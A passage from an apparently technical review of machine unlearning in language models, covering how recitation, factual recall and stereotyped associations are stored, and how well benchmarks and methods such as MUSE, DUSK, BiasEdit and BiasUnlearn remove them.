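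Models may also retrieve many stored passages through the same attention mechanism. Nguyen and colleagues trained their one-layer transformers on one set of random strings and then on a second set, which made the models forget the first. When they restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance again. A classifier could also identify strings from the attention layer's output with over 80% accuracy, even strings the model had never seen, but its accuracy was well under 50% when it used the MLP's output. They conclude that attention passes on information about which string the model is reading, and the MLP stores what comes next.

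If language models divide these functions between layers in a similar way, that would explain why Eichin and colleagues found the highest self-alignment in MLP layers, while most of the weights whose removal stopped recitation were in attention layers. Removing those weights may have blocked the signal that identifies the passage and left most of the stored content in place. This is a conjecture, because random bits lack the structure that lets a language model fill in missing words.

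One would expect such a block to fail, and recitation to return, when the prompt changes slightly. Huang and colleagues tested three existing removal methods on GPT-Neo 125M by moving the boundaries of the prompt or swapping single words for similar ones. For two of the methods, gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model still recited in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the altered ones. The third method, which prunes neurons, was less affected by the changes but often left the model repeating itself.

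A passage can seem to be gone when the model still has it memorized. In one example from Stoehr and colleagues, a changed prompt led the model to write "03" where a newsletter's sign-up text has "three actions", but the model then continued with the memorized text word for word. This continuation scores zero on a metric that counts matching tokens up to the first error.

A shared route also makes it hard to remove one passage alone. Blocking the route might stop the model from reciting the Velling post, but it would probably affect how the model recites Bible verses and software licenses, which many users want quoted correctly.

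## Facts that can be stated in many wordings

A model that can no longer recite the Velling post may still answer that Velling works at Harrow Lake Hospital. The fact stays the same when it is paraphrased, while a single different token ends a verbatim copy of the post. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, here (Dana Velling, employer, Harrow Lake Hospital). A model that has learned the fact must connect the name to the hospital in some way that does not depend on the exact words between them.

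### From the name to the answer

The standard account of how models do this dates from 2022 and 2023. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, disturbed a model's input and then restored internal activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. Their results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then traced how the answer reaches the end of the prompt, where the model must produce it. They studied GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, testing each on about 1,200 prompts it completed correctly. Their running example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple".

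The process begins at the last token of the name, "Music". Early MLP blocks add vectors to the residual stream there until it contains information about many things associated with Beats Music. Geva and colleagues read such a vector by passing it through the model's output layer, as if it came from the final layer, and looking at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top tokens were words that appear on Wikipedia in connection with the subject. The share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the name's input embeddings.

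Attention then carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention heads at that token use the relation to extract "Apple" from the enriched vector. Geva and colleagues tested this order by blocking attention in a few neighboring layers at a time. When the last token could not attend to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt reduced the probability by 35–45%. This effect came at lower layers, so the relation arrives before the information about the subject.

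Attention heads extracted the answer this way in about 70% of the predictions. The heads' own weights often contained the link between subject and attribute, so even on this account the MLP blocks do not store all of the factual associations.

The account explains why rewording a prompt does little to impair recall. "Where does Dana Velling work?" and "The hospital that employs Dana Velling is" both contain her name, so they trigger the same enrichment. It also suggests why reversed questions are harder for a model. If somebody asks which nurse works nights at Harrow Lake, the early layers enrich the hospital's name, but Velling may not be among the associations they add.

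### More than one route to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined the enrichment stage in two newer models, with 2,000 prompts for each, to find out which layers have to process the name in a prompt before the model can answer. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

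They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model could answer without processing the name further. To test a layer, they copied its vectors for Merkel's name into all higher layers, so that the vectors stayed the same from there on, and checked whether the model still answered "German".

Then they searched for layers the model could do without. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and put the Gates activations into the layers they wanted to skip. Merkel's vectors went directly from each of the other layers to the next. If the answer was still "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary for this fact. Starting from the input, the search skipped as many layers as it could at each step, and the remaining layers formed a path. To look for a second path, they repeated the search but allowed it to end at any layer.

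| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the name is finished | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the input embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

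These results are consistent with the older account that the model finishes processing the name fairly early. They do not fit the idea that a fact sits in one particular MLP layer, because nearly every path needed several layers. The finished vector alone was often not enough to produce the correct answer. When Hochman and colleagues gave the higher layers Merkel's finished vector but filled the lower ones with Gates activations, Llama answered correctly in only about 56% of cases and Qwen in 44%. The model apparently also uses earlier versions of the name's vector when it processes later tokens.

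The three adjectives in the paper's title are not equally well supported. "Distributed" holds for both models. "Non-contiguous" is mainly true of Qwen, since two-thirds of the Llama paths used every layer up to the end and the average skip was 0.7 layers. "Redundant" is true in the sense that the weights can compute the answer in more than one way. In about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path even worked with the late part of the other. But Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether the model normally uses the second path or whether it is a remnant of training that only their intervention brings out.

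Either possibility could make removal incomplete. An edit aimed at the layers that normally look up Velling's employer could leave a deeper path intact, and the model might start using a previously unused path once the first one fails.

### Neurons that respond to one name

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, seem to find almost the opposite, since single neurons produce most of their effects. They took 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities and wrote many short prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every MLP neuron they recorded the activation $z$ at the last token of the name, standardized against 399 unrelated prompts, and computed

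$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to an entity's name regardless of the question about that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the model needs these neurons by multiplying their activations by negative numbers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered the score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similar effect specific to their own entity.

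They also tested whether the model could recall facts about an entity without seeing its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave "X" the average vector of many entities, and then activated one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, the right token was among the top five 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% with no neuron activated or with a different entity's neuron. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because they chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity.

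Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. This is consistent with neurons that represent entities rather than strings of letters, but the tests cover only a few names. Some neurons in the full list may respond to a word as much as to an entity. Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the activation at the end of the name.

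The finding also depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 neurons each passed the suppression test, but only 5 of the 40 could restore facts. In OLMo-7B, 23 of the 37 neurons that passed could restore them.

The findings on redundant paths and on entity neurons conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different steps. An entity neuron signals to later layers which entity the prompt names, while Hochman and colleagues traced how the layers get from the name to one particular attribute. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to circuits that are spread out. The suppression test also doesn't rule out a second route. Multiplying an activation by −3 not only removes the neuron's normal contribution but also adds the reverse of its value vector to the residual stream, which every later layer reads, including any on a backup path.

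The findings conflict somewhat on whether the model needs a separate step to identify the person. Hochman and colleagues could reconstruct the full name from the vectors along only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. This does not rule out the entity neurons, because a neuron could signal an identity without making the name readable in this way. Yona and colleagues also found their clearest effects in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not study. Running the path search on that model with an entity neuron set to zero would be a more direct test.

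Even where entity neurons exist, suppressing one would remove too much in the Velling case, because it should affect everything the model knows about her and the request concerns only her employer. Suppression would better suit a request to forget a whole person. However, the evidence is clearest for famous entities, and people who ask for the removal of private facts are usually not famous.

### When the wording goes and the facts stay

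If recitation and factual recall use partly different machinery, unlearning might remove one and leave the other. *MUSE* has a separate score for each:

$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{\text{start}}),\, x_{\text{rest}}\big), \qquad \text{KnowMem} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(q,a)} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big).$$

VerbMem is the average score on the continuation test described earlier over $N$ passages, where $f$ is the model. KnowMem is the average overlap between the model's answers to $M$ questions about the same texts and the correct answers. For example, one question, based on a news article, is about which post a Scottish politician has taken up. Both scores are still in use, for instance in *GROM* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that needs no iterative fine-tuning.

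The two scores are not fully independent. One of the *MUSE* questions about the Harry Potter books asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the correct answer is a line of dialogue from the book. A model that can no longer reproduce the wording would do badly on that question even if it could still describe the scene.

In the benchmark's first tests, on models with 7 billion parameters, most of the eight unlearning methods reduced both kinds of memorization to some degree. Two were especially effective, but they also sharply reduced the model's knowledge of the retain set. *Negative preference optimization* lowers the probability of the forget set relative to the original model. The *task vector* method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

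Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built DUSK, a benchmark in which the same facts appear in several documents. It contains profiles of 120 invented professors, each written in five styles, such as an interview, a magazine feature and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, in a different style each time. The other sixty are split among the documents, so each document has 12 professors who appear nowhere else. Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then applied nine unlearning methods to remove one of them. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the model without that document.

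| Score (0–100) | Before unlearning | Never trained on the document | After unlearning, nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the document's wording | 63.8 | 35.5 | 12.5–44.5 |
| Facts only in that document | 83.8 | 5.2 | 24.3–55.1 |
| Facts also in the other documents | 98.6 | 98.3 | 33.5–74.0 |
| Facts only in the other documents | 88.7 | 84.8 | 50.7–69.6 |
| Six general benchmarks | 40.3 | 40.6 | 35.8–40.3 |

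Seven of the nine methods reduced the overlap in wording to below that of the model that had never seen the document. None came close to that model on the facts, where even the lowest score, 24.3, was more than four times that model's 5.2. A tester who checked only whether the model could still recite the document would have passed most of these methods.

This is good evidence that a model can lose the wording while keeping many of the facts, but the separation is partial. In seven of the nine cases, the score for the document's own facts fell by more than half. Jeung and colleagues also stopped each method once the score for facts found only in the other documents had dropped below 70. Longer training would probably have removed more of the target facts, but also damaged the rest more. The wording test is also harder, because a long continuation gives a damaged model many chances to go wrong,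 whereas most of the answers in DUSK are a word or two. Some of the gap may come from this difference in length rather than from wording and facts being stored separately.

The third row of the table also applies to the Velling case. If a local newspaper had also reported where she works, and the request covered only the forum post, the fact should survive, as it would in a model trained without the post. In DUSK, unlearning badly damaged facts of this kind, although four other documents supported them. Relative to the model that never saw the document, eight of the nine methods damaged these facts more than facts found only in the other documents. Removing the text is a different request from removing the information, and these methods did neither exactly.

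### Forgetting in one format only

A fact can also seem gone when the tester has asked for it in only one way. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, applied four unlearning methods to facts about 200 well-known people, then asked for the same knowledge in different formats and measured how much probability the model still gave the correct answer.

One method trains the model to refuse questions about a person. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain questions, which resemble the training examples, but by 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and less than 6% on multiple-choice questions. On plain questions about other people, the probability of correct answers also fell by 48%, so the model had largely learned to refuse questions in that format, whoever they were about.

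Gradient ascent, which trains directly against texts about the person, had a different weakness. Its reductions were 42% on plain questions and 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences, but only 20% on multiple-choice questions and 15% when the model had to spell out the answer character by character. If the training texts contain Stephen King's year of birth, the method makes the token "1947" less likely in sentences about him, but it doesn't affect the letter "A", which may be the label of the same answer in a multiple-choice test.

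Even perfect erasure could not bring the multiple-choice probability to zero, because a model with no information about King would still pick the right letter some of the time. But the effect of chance guessing is too small to explain why the probability fell by less than 6%.

Ye and colleagues argue that unlearning should act on the model's recognition of the person, which all formats share. Their method changes one MLP matrix so that the internal vector for "Stephen King" becomes the vector for someone else, such as Donald Trump. The reductions in Llama3 rose to 71% on plain questions and 60% on fill-in-the-blank sentences, but only to 25% on multiple choice and 29% on spelled-out answers. Knowledge about other people fell by less than 8% in every format. The method is more selective than the others, but its effect still depends on the format. It also makes the model give false answers,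 because the model responds to questions about King with facts about Trump.

### How the training text affects removal

The wording of the original training data also matters. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on facts about invented people, using either one sentence or three paraphrases per fact. They then unlearned the target facts with increasing strength and tracked how fast these disappeared compared with the other facts. Their main score is 0.5 if both disappear at the same rate, and higher if the target facts disappear first.

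Training on paraphrases gave an equal or better result in 44 of 48 comparisons, though the gains were mostly small. For example, with gradient ascent on the original training sentences, the score in Llama3-8B rose from 0.55 to 0.62.

This is a little surprising because paraphrases also make a fact easier to recall. In the same model, they raised the average probability of the right answer under a new wording from 0.44 to 0.64. One possible explanation is that a model that has seen several wordings links the fact less closely to any one of them, so unlearning on one wording also affects the others. Wu and colleagues did not look inside the models to test this.

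Facts were harder to separate when they came from the same piece of text. When each training text was a short biography that mixed many facts, the scores for removing individual facts were mostly close to 0.5, so the methods removed neighboring facts almost as fast as the targets. Removing everything about a person, instead of scattered facts about many people, raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13, and writing each fact of a biography as a separate sentence raised them by 0.09 to 0.14.

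The first sentence of the Velling post combines her job, her shift and her employer. On this evidence, removing only the employer would be harder than it would be if each detail had its own sentence. But the experiments used little fine-tuning data, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for facts learned in a model's main training.

### Why forgetting Paris disturbs Madrid

Facts that merely resemble each other can also interfere with each other. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight update that would make Llama-3.2-1B forget "The capital of France is Paris" and compared its direction with the updates for other sentences. If two updates point the same way, a small step along either one makes both answers less likely.

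The update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84% similar to the update for "The capital of France is Paris". Sondej and Yang point out that training can make "Paris" less likely at the end of the sentence about France in many ways. It can weaken the link between France and Paris, but it can also weaken what the model has learned about the word "capital", or its tendency to produce an answer after "is". The last two changes affect the sentence about Madrid just as much.

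The arithmetic of the update shows how this happens. For one weight matrix and one answer token, the update is proportional to $g a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. For two facts, it follows that

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(a_1, a_2)\,\cos(g_1, g_2).$$

The updates can therefore be separated if either the activations or the gradients differ. Sondej and Yang found that the activations just before the answer were very similar across facts, and that the gradients were also similar, but less so. The activations contained mostly general information and little that was specific to France.

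The same comparison gave low similarity for more distant facts, such as 7–10% for sentences about salt and diamonds, and about zero for "The library is quiet". The same fact about Paris had 54% similarity in German and 48% in Spanish, but only 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. The update would therefore affect a different fact in the same English sentence more than the target fact in any of these languages, and a user who asked in Portuguese might still get the answer.

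These percentages compare the directions of weight updates in a model with 1 billion parameters. They do not measure how many answers about Spain the model would lose, which also depends on how long training continues and what the retain set protects. In *MUSE*, the retain set for the Harry Potter books consists of fan-wiki articles about the same books, and *GROM* uses a retain weight of 80 for the books and 10 for the news articles.

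Sondej and Yang propose to filter the update. Before changing any weights, they remove the components that activations and gradients have in common across many texts, so that mostly the fact-specific part remains. This assumes that the common components are irrelevant to the target, which is reasonable for a fact about one country or one nurse. They expect the method to fail for tendencies, because the representations behind a tendency are often common across the training texts, so the filter would remove what the update is supposed to change.

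## Stereotyped associations between groups and traits

A tester can check whether a model has lost the fact about Velling's employer by asking who employs Velling. That does not work for the link between nurses and women, because any single sentence about a female nurse may be true. To detect the link, a tester has to compare the probabilities the model assigns to many sentences.

### A score with its target in the middle

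Researchers often make this comparison with StereoSet, a benchmark from 2021 that covers gender, profession, race and religion. Each item is a *triplet* with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless version. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, illustrate the format with "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", which becomes stereotyped with "soft", anti-stereotyped with "determined" and meaningless with "fish". The tester computes the average log probability $P$ that the model gives to the tokens of each version, and then two percentages over all triplets:

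$$SS = 100\cdot\text{share}\,[P(x_{\text{stereo}}) > P(x_{\text{anti}})]$$

$$LMS = 50\cdot\big(\text{share}\,[P(x_{\text{stereo}}) > P(x_{\text{mless}})] + \text{share}\,[P(x_{\text{anti}}) > P(x_{\text{mless}})]\big)$$

The *stereotype score* (SS) is the percentage of triplets in which the model prefers the stereotype. The *language modeling score* (LMS) measures how often it prefers a meaningful version to nonsense. An ideal model has an LMS of 100 and an SS of 50.

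Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 70 of 100 triplets. To reach the target, it has to reverse its preference in 20 of them. If an unlearning method carried on until the score was 0, the model would prefer the anti-stereotype every time, which is as consistent a bias as a score of 100. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, uses a combined score that treats both directions alike:

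$$iCAT = LMS\cdot\frac{\min(SS,\,100-SS)}{50}$$

A model with an LMS of 90 gets 54 points if its stereotype score is 70, 90 points if it is 50, 54 points if it is 30, and no points if it is 0.

Removing a stereotype therefore means balancing probabilities. For Velling's employer, a lower probability of "Harrow Lake" is better, down to the very low value in a model that never saw the post. For a stereotype, lowering the probability first reduces the bias and then creates the opposite one. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as making a neutral word equally likely whichever group the context names. Like the pronoun ratio of 1, this target is open to dispute where groups really do differ.

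The stereotype score doesn't quite measure that kind of equality. It compares two traits for one group, whereas the definition compares one trait across groups. A model might prefer "soft" to "determined" for girls only because it finds "soft" more likely in general, in which case it would prefer it for boys too. Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026), in *WarBias*, correct for this in their benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people. They score each sentence against a copy in which a neutral word such as "people" replaces the group:

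$$\delta(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_{\text{neutral}})$$

The model counts as preferring the stereotype if its $\delta$ is higher than that of the counter-stereotype. The correction also helps control for sentence length. The counter-stereotype is longer in 84% of the triplets, so the total log probability would favor the stereotype, while the average log probability per token would favor the counter-stereotype.

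The stereotype score also depends on the format of the test items. D'Souza measured a score of 61.7 for GPT-2 Small when a single word filled a blank, but 50.2 when a whole sentence followed the context. Someone who used only the second format would have concluded that the model was unbiased.

A model can also score 50 because it no longer distinguishes one sentence from another, so a stereotype score means little without the LMS. When Xu and colleagues trained their editing method without the term that protects ordinary language, the gender score of GPT2-medium, a model with 355 million parameters, was 52.6, close to ideal. But its LMS fell by 52 points from 93, and the model ranked meaningless sentences above meaningful ones more often than not.

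### Is a stereotype a fact about a group?

A stereotype can be written as a triple, like the fact about Velling's employer. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) write one as (young people, lack, work ethic) and treat it like the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They suspected that models store stereotypes and facts the same way. To test this, they took 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, another benchmark, and had GPT-4o mini express each in ten sentences with the group left blank, such as "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic". They ran the test on four versions of BERT, an older type of model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text.

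They then applied a method that earlier researchers had developed to find neurons for facts. The method raises an MLP neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the probability of the missing word. On average, only 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype had a large effect across the wordings, and different stereotypes shared few of them. The number of neurons and the layers they were in closely matched the earlier findings for facts.

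This is the best evidence that a stereotype is stored like a fact, but it is limited. The method keeps only neurons above a threshold, so the low count partly reflects where the researchers set it. The experiment also started from stereotypes already written as triples, which leaves out whatever doesn't fit that form. In WarBias, 15 of the 120 stereotypes are about what a group *should* do, for example that veterans "must always remain unbreakable". Retraining on better facts would not correct such a claim, because it expresses a demand.

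A fact should also persist when reworded, but the measured gender stereotypes mostly did not. Xu and colleagues replaced the trait words in their test sentences with synonyms from a lexical database. In four unedited models, the gender score fell from 66–72 to 45–53. Some of this drop may be noise, because an automatically chosen synonym often fits the sentence badly. Even so, a model that linked girls with softness as firmly as Ireland with Dublin should have shown more of that link with the synonyms. In Llama3-8B, the race score fell less, from 65 to 59.

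Xu and colleagues also argue that debiasing is harder than editing a fact because it has to lower one probability and raise another. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because replacing an orchestra's former conductor with the current one also makes one name less likely and another more likely. Debiasing differs in that the edit has to stop when the two probabilities are equal.

Removing some stereotypes from a model also weakens others, which should not happen if they are separate items. Makovska and colleagues trained models on some stereotypes about veterans or displaced people, and the models' preference for others that shared no underlying claim with the training set also fell. Spillover alone proves little, since unlearning also damaged unrelated facts in the experiments described earlier, but general damage would not explain why the change here went in a consistent direction.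 The training may have taught the models something about the whole group, or about the kind of sentence the benchmark uses as a counter-stereotype.

Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, go further and conclude that the mechanisms for stereotypes are decoupled from factual knowledge. Their evidence is that they reduced stereotypes, including ones they had not trained on, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 5 points or less. This shows that the model kept its general knowledge, but not whether it kept facts about the same groups, where overlap with stereotypes would be most likely.

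A model could well store a single stereotyped statement the way it stores any other claim. The bias scores measure a preference across many such statements, and its spread to new statements suggests that at least part of it is a disposition.

### Four searches for the location

A stereotype might depend on a few components, whether it is an item or a disposition. Voria and colleagues say that it does in BERT. D'Souza found components from which a probe can detect stereotypes but which hardly affect what the model writes. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) summarize their answer in their title, *Localized, unstable, and entangled*. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) found neurons whose removal reduces bias substantially, though sometimes with serious drawbacks.

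| Study | Models | What the search looked for | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | BERT, 110 and 340 million parameters | MLP neurons that make the missing group word more likely | Perplexity of that word up about 70–130%; up 30–100% for stereotypes of other types |
| D'Souza | GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B | Parts of attention-head outputs that a probe relies on | Stereotype score down 0.1 and 0.5 points |
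| Prama and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Large, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B | Connections that affect how positive the next word is | Bias down 3–36%; down 2–10% with random connections |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | MLP neurons that widen the gap between two group words | Bias in answers down 22–85%; general accuracy down 1.5–10.3 points |

Much of the conflict comes from the criterion for choosing components. D'Souza trained a classifier to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences using the outputs of the attention heads. It was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama. Removing about 5% of the individual numbers in those outputs reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza zeroed about 400 of these numbers while the model ran, the stereotype score moved only from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 Small and from 58.22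 to 57.68 in Llama.

D'Souza attributes this to redundancy, arguing that the bias is a direction in the residual stream, so many other components still carry it. That is possible, but another result points to a simpler explanation. A classifier that saw only GPT-2's input embeddings, before any layer had processed the sentence, also reached 73%. It could have learned that stereotyped sentences tend to contain unpleasant words like "dirty", without learning anything about how the model connects such words with a group. If so, there is little reason to expect that removing what this classifier relies on would change the model's preferences.

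The other three searches chose components by their influence on the model's output, and intervening on those components had larger effects. However, not all three searches measured stereotyping. Voria and colleagues measured BERT's confidence in the group word that completes the stereotype. Switching off the neurons could have made "young people" and "old people" both less likely without changing the model's preference between them. In one BERT model, perplexity on stereotypes from other categories rose by about 100%, nearly as much as the 130% rise on the target category. The neurons may therefore help the model name social groups in general.

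Gamboa and colleagues avoided the problem by tracing a difference. For "___ are always too sensitive about things", they let $d_1$ be "Women" and $d_2$ be "Men" and gave each neuron with normal activation $w$ the score

$$IG^2(w) = \frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\,\big[P(d_1\mid\tfrac{k}{m}w)-P(d_2\mid\tfrac{k}{m}w)\big]}{\partial w}.$$

A neuron that makes both words more likely by the same amount gets a score of zero. Switching off the highest-scoring neurons reduced bias by 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, 26% in Olmo-3-7B and 22% in Gemma-3-4B. Switching off neurons chosen for responding selectively to biased text reduced it by only 20%, 5% and 1%, respectively. This again suggests that responding to stereotypes and causing them are different properties.

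The size of the effect in Llama needs some caution because of how the researchers measured bias. They used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people from different groups. In its ambiguous items the text doesn't reveal the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score for these items is

$$s = (1-\text{accuracy})\cdot\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}-1\right).$$

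A model that guesses at random picks the stereotyped person in half of its wrong answers, so its bias score is 0, which is also the ideal score. Llama's bias score fell from 0.47 to 0.07, but its accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell, from 53% to 43%, so some of the apparent debiasing may just be more random guessing. Olmo is better evidence of debiasing, because its bias score fell by a quarter and its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

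The problem of damage is clearest in the work of Prama and colleagues, who measured "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue text about "we" more positively than text about "they". They used 660 prompts and a dictionary of word happiness. For each connection between two components, they estimated how much the positivity of the next word would change if the connection carried activations from an altered prompt. Removing the top 1–5% of connections eliminated most of the total estimated effect, which is what they mean by "localized". The measured effect was much smaller. Patching the top 1% of connections lowered the bias by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama-3 8B, and it badly damaged performance on tests of grammar, common sense and text prediction. Patching random connections also caused damage, so part of the reduction in bias probably comes from general disruption.

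The results of D'Souza and of Prama and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, the only model both studies used, are more similar than their conclusions suggest. One study reports that the bias is spread out and the other that it is localized, but both intervened on selected components and changed the measured bias only slightly.

Prama and colleagues use "unstable" to mean that the important connections change with further training. They fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts, and compared the top 300 connections before and after. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of those for positive continuations about "us", but Llama-2 kept only 2%. After training meant to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top connections, while Llama-3 kept none of those for "us". A list of components made for one version of a model may therefore be of little use for the next.

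The location also varies with the language and the group. Gamboa and colleagues took the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each of four languages and each of seven types of bias. Any two languages shared only 7–31% of these neurons, with English and Chinese sharing the most and pairs that included Filipino sharing the fewest. Any two types of bias shared 11–81%. In Llama, most of the neurons were in the last two layers, but those for bias about disability were concentrated in earlier ones. An intervention developed using English sentences could miss much of the same model's bias in Filipino.

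These studies show that some components influence biased output more than others, particularly when the search traces a difference between groups, but none shows a separate store of stereotypes that can be removed cleanly. A more decisive comparison would run all four searches on one model, score them with one measure, and include the same number and type of randomly chosen components.

### Training a model to stop at 50

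Methods that change the weights through training can optimize for balance directly. BiasEdit (Xu and colleagues) trains small auxiliary networks to compute changes to the MLP weights in a few layers. The training loss is lowest when the model gives the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence the same probability, and a second term penalizes changes to the probabilities for the meaningless version. In Llama3-8B, this lowered the gender score from 72.3 to 49.2, the race score from 65.0 to 53.5 and the religion score from 60.9 to 51.1.

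The edit did more damage than the paper's phrase "little to no impact" suggests. On the gender items, Llama's LMS fell from 95.8 to 82.4, meaning that the model ranked nonsense above a meaningful word in about 18% of comparisons, up from about 4%. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70% to 65%, though two other benchmarks changed by less than 2 points. Editing the upper layers did less harm than editing the lowest ones, perhaps because every later layer builds on a change made near the input.

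Liu and colleagues reran BiasEdit on Llama3-8B with a wider set of items and got a worse result: the stereotype score was 45.2, and LMS fell by 26 points. Their own method, BiasUnlearn, lowered the stereotype score from 67.7 to 51.7 and reduced LMS by only 0.4 points. It uses negative preference optimization to make stereotyped sentences less likely, ordinary training to make anti-stereotyped ones more likely, and a penalty for changes on unrelated text.

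Unlike in most unlearning methods, the forget and retain losses in this combination both push the model toward the anti-stereotype, and neither stops pushing when the score reaches 50. Liu and colleagues therefore mix some anti-stereotyped sentences into the forget set. They also check the score for each type of bias during training and swap the forget and retain sets once it falls below 50, which reverses the push. Representation misdirection, which uses a random target vector, has no such balance point.

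The mixed-in sentences and the penalty on unrelated text both made a measurable difference. After 1,000 training steps on GPT2-large, the full method had a score of 53.7 and an LMS of 93.0. Without the mixed-in sentences, the score was 44.7 and the LMS 86.8. Without the penalty, they were 43.1 and 88.2. Leaving out the training on anti-stereotyped sentences gave a score that looked more balanced, 47.6, but the LMS fell to 57.7. Liu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The score kept falling with more steps, so the result depended on stopping at the right moment.

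BiasUnlearn uses the stereotype score to control its own training, so a good score on StereoSet is weaker evidence than a good score elsewhere. Llama3-8B also came close to balance on CrowS-Pairs, with 49.6 for gender, 50.3 for race and 52.4 for religion. When Liu and colleagues added the weight changes to the chat version of Llama3-8B, its stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8. They infer that the bias comes from the model's main training and survives the later training that turns it into a chat model.

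In BiasGym, Islam and colleagues left the model's existing weights unchanged. They added one new token to the vocabulary for an invented country and trained only that token's vectors on 500 short texts that apply a stereotype to the country, such as always being late. The token reliably brings out the stereotype, so it can help identify the attention heads involved. The researchers then either switched off those heads or steered the activations along the difference between biased and unbiased texts. Another language model rated how stereotyped the outputs about real countries were, from 0 to 3.

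In Llama-8B, the average fell from 1.49 to 0.73 with the heads switched off and to 0.57 with steering. Most of that improvement came from the prompt, because both versions also included an instruction to avoid the stereotype, which alone brought the average down to 0.83. In a separate test without the instruction, switching off 12 heads identified only with the new token gave 1.14, hardly better than the 1.22 for random heads. The search does work to some extent, since the selected heads had a clearer advantage over random ones in the other four models. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, for example, the selected heads gave 0.91 and random heads 1.19.

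A scale from 0 to 3 also cannot show whether a bias has reversed, because a model that praised every group it used to insult might still score 0. Islam and colleagues therefore tested BiasGym on StereoSet as well, where all their results for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B were between 49 and 54.

### Past the balance point

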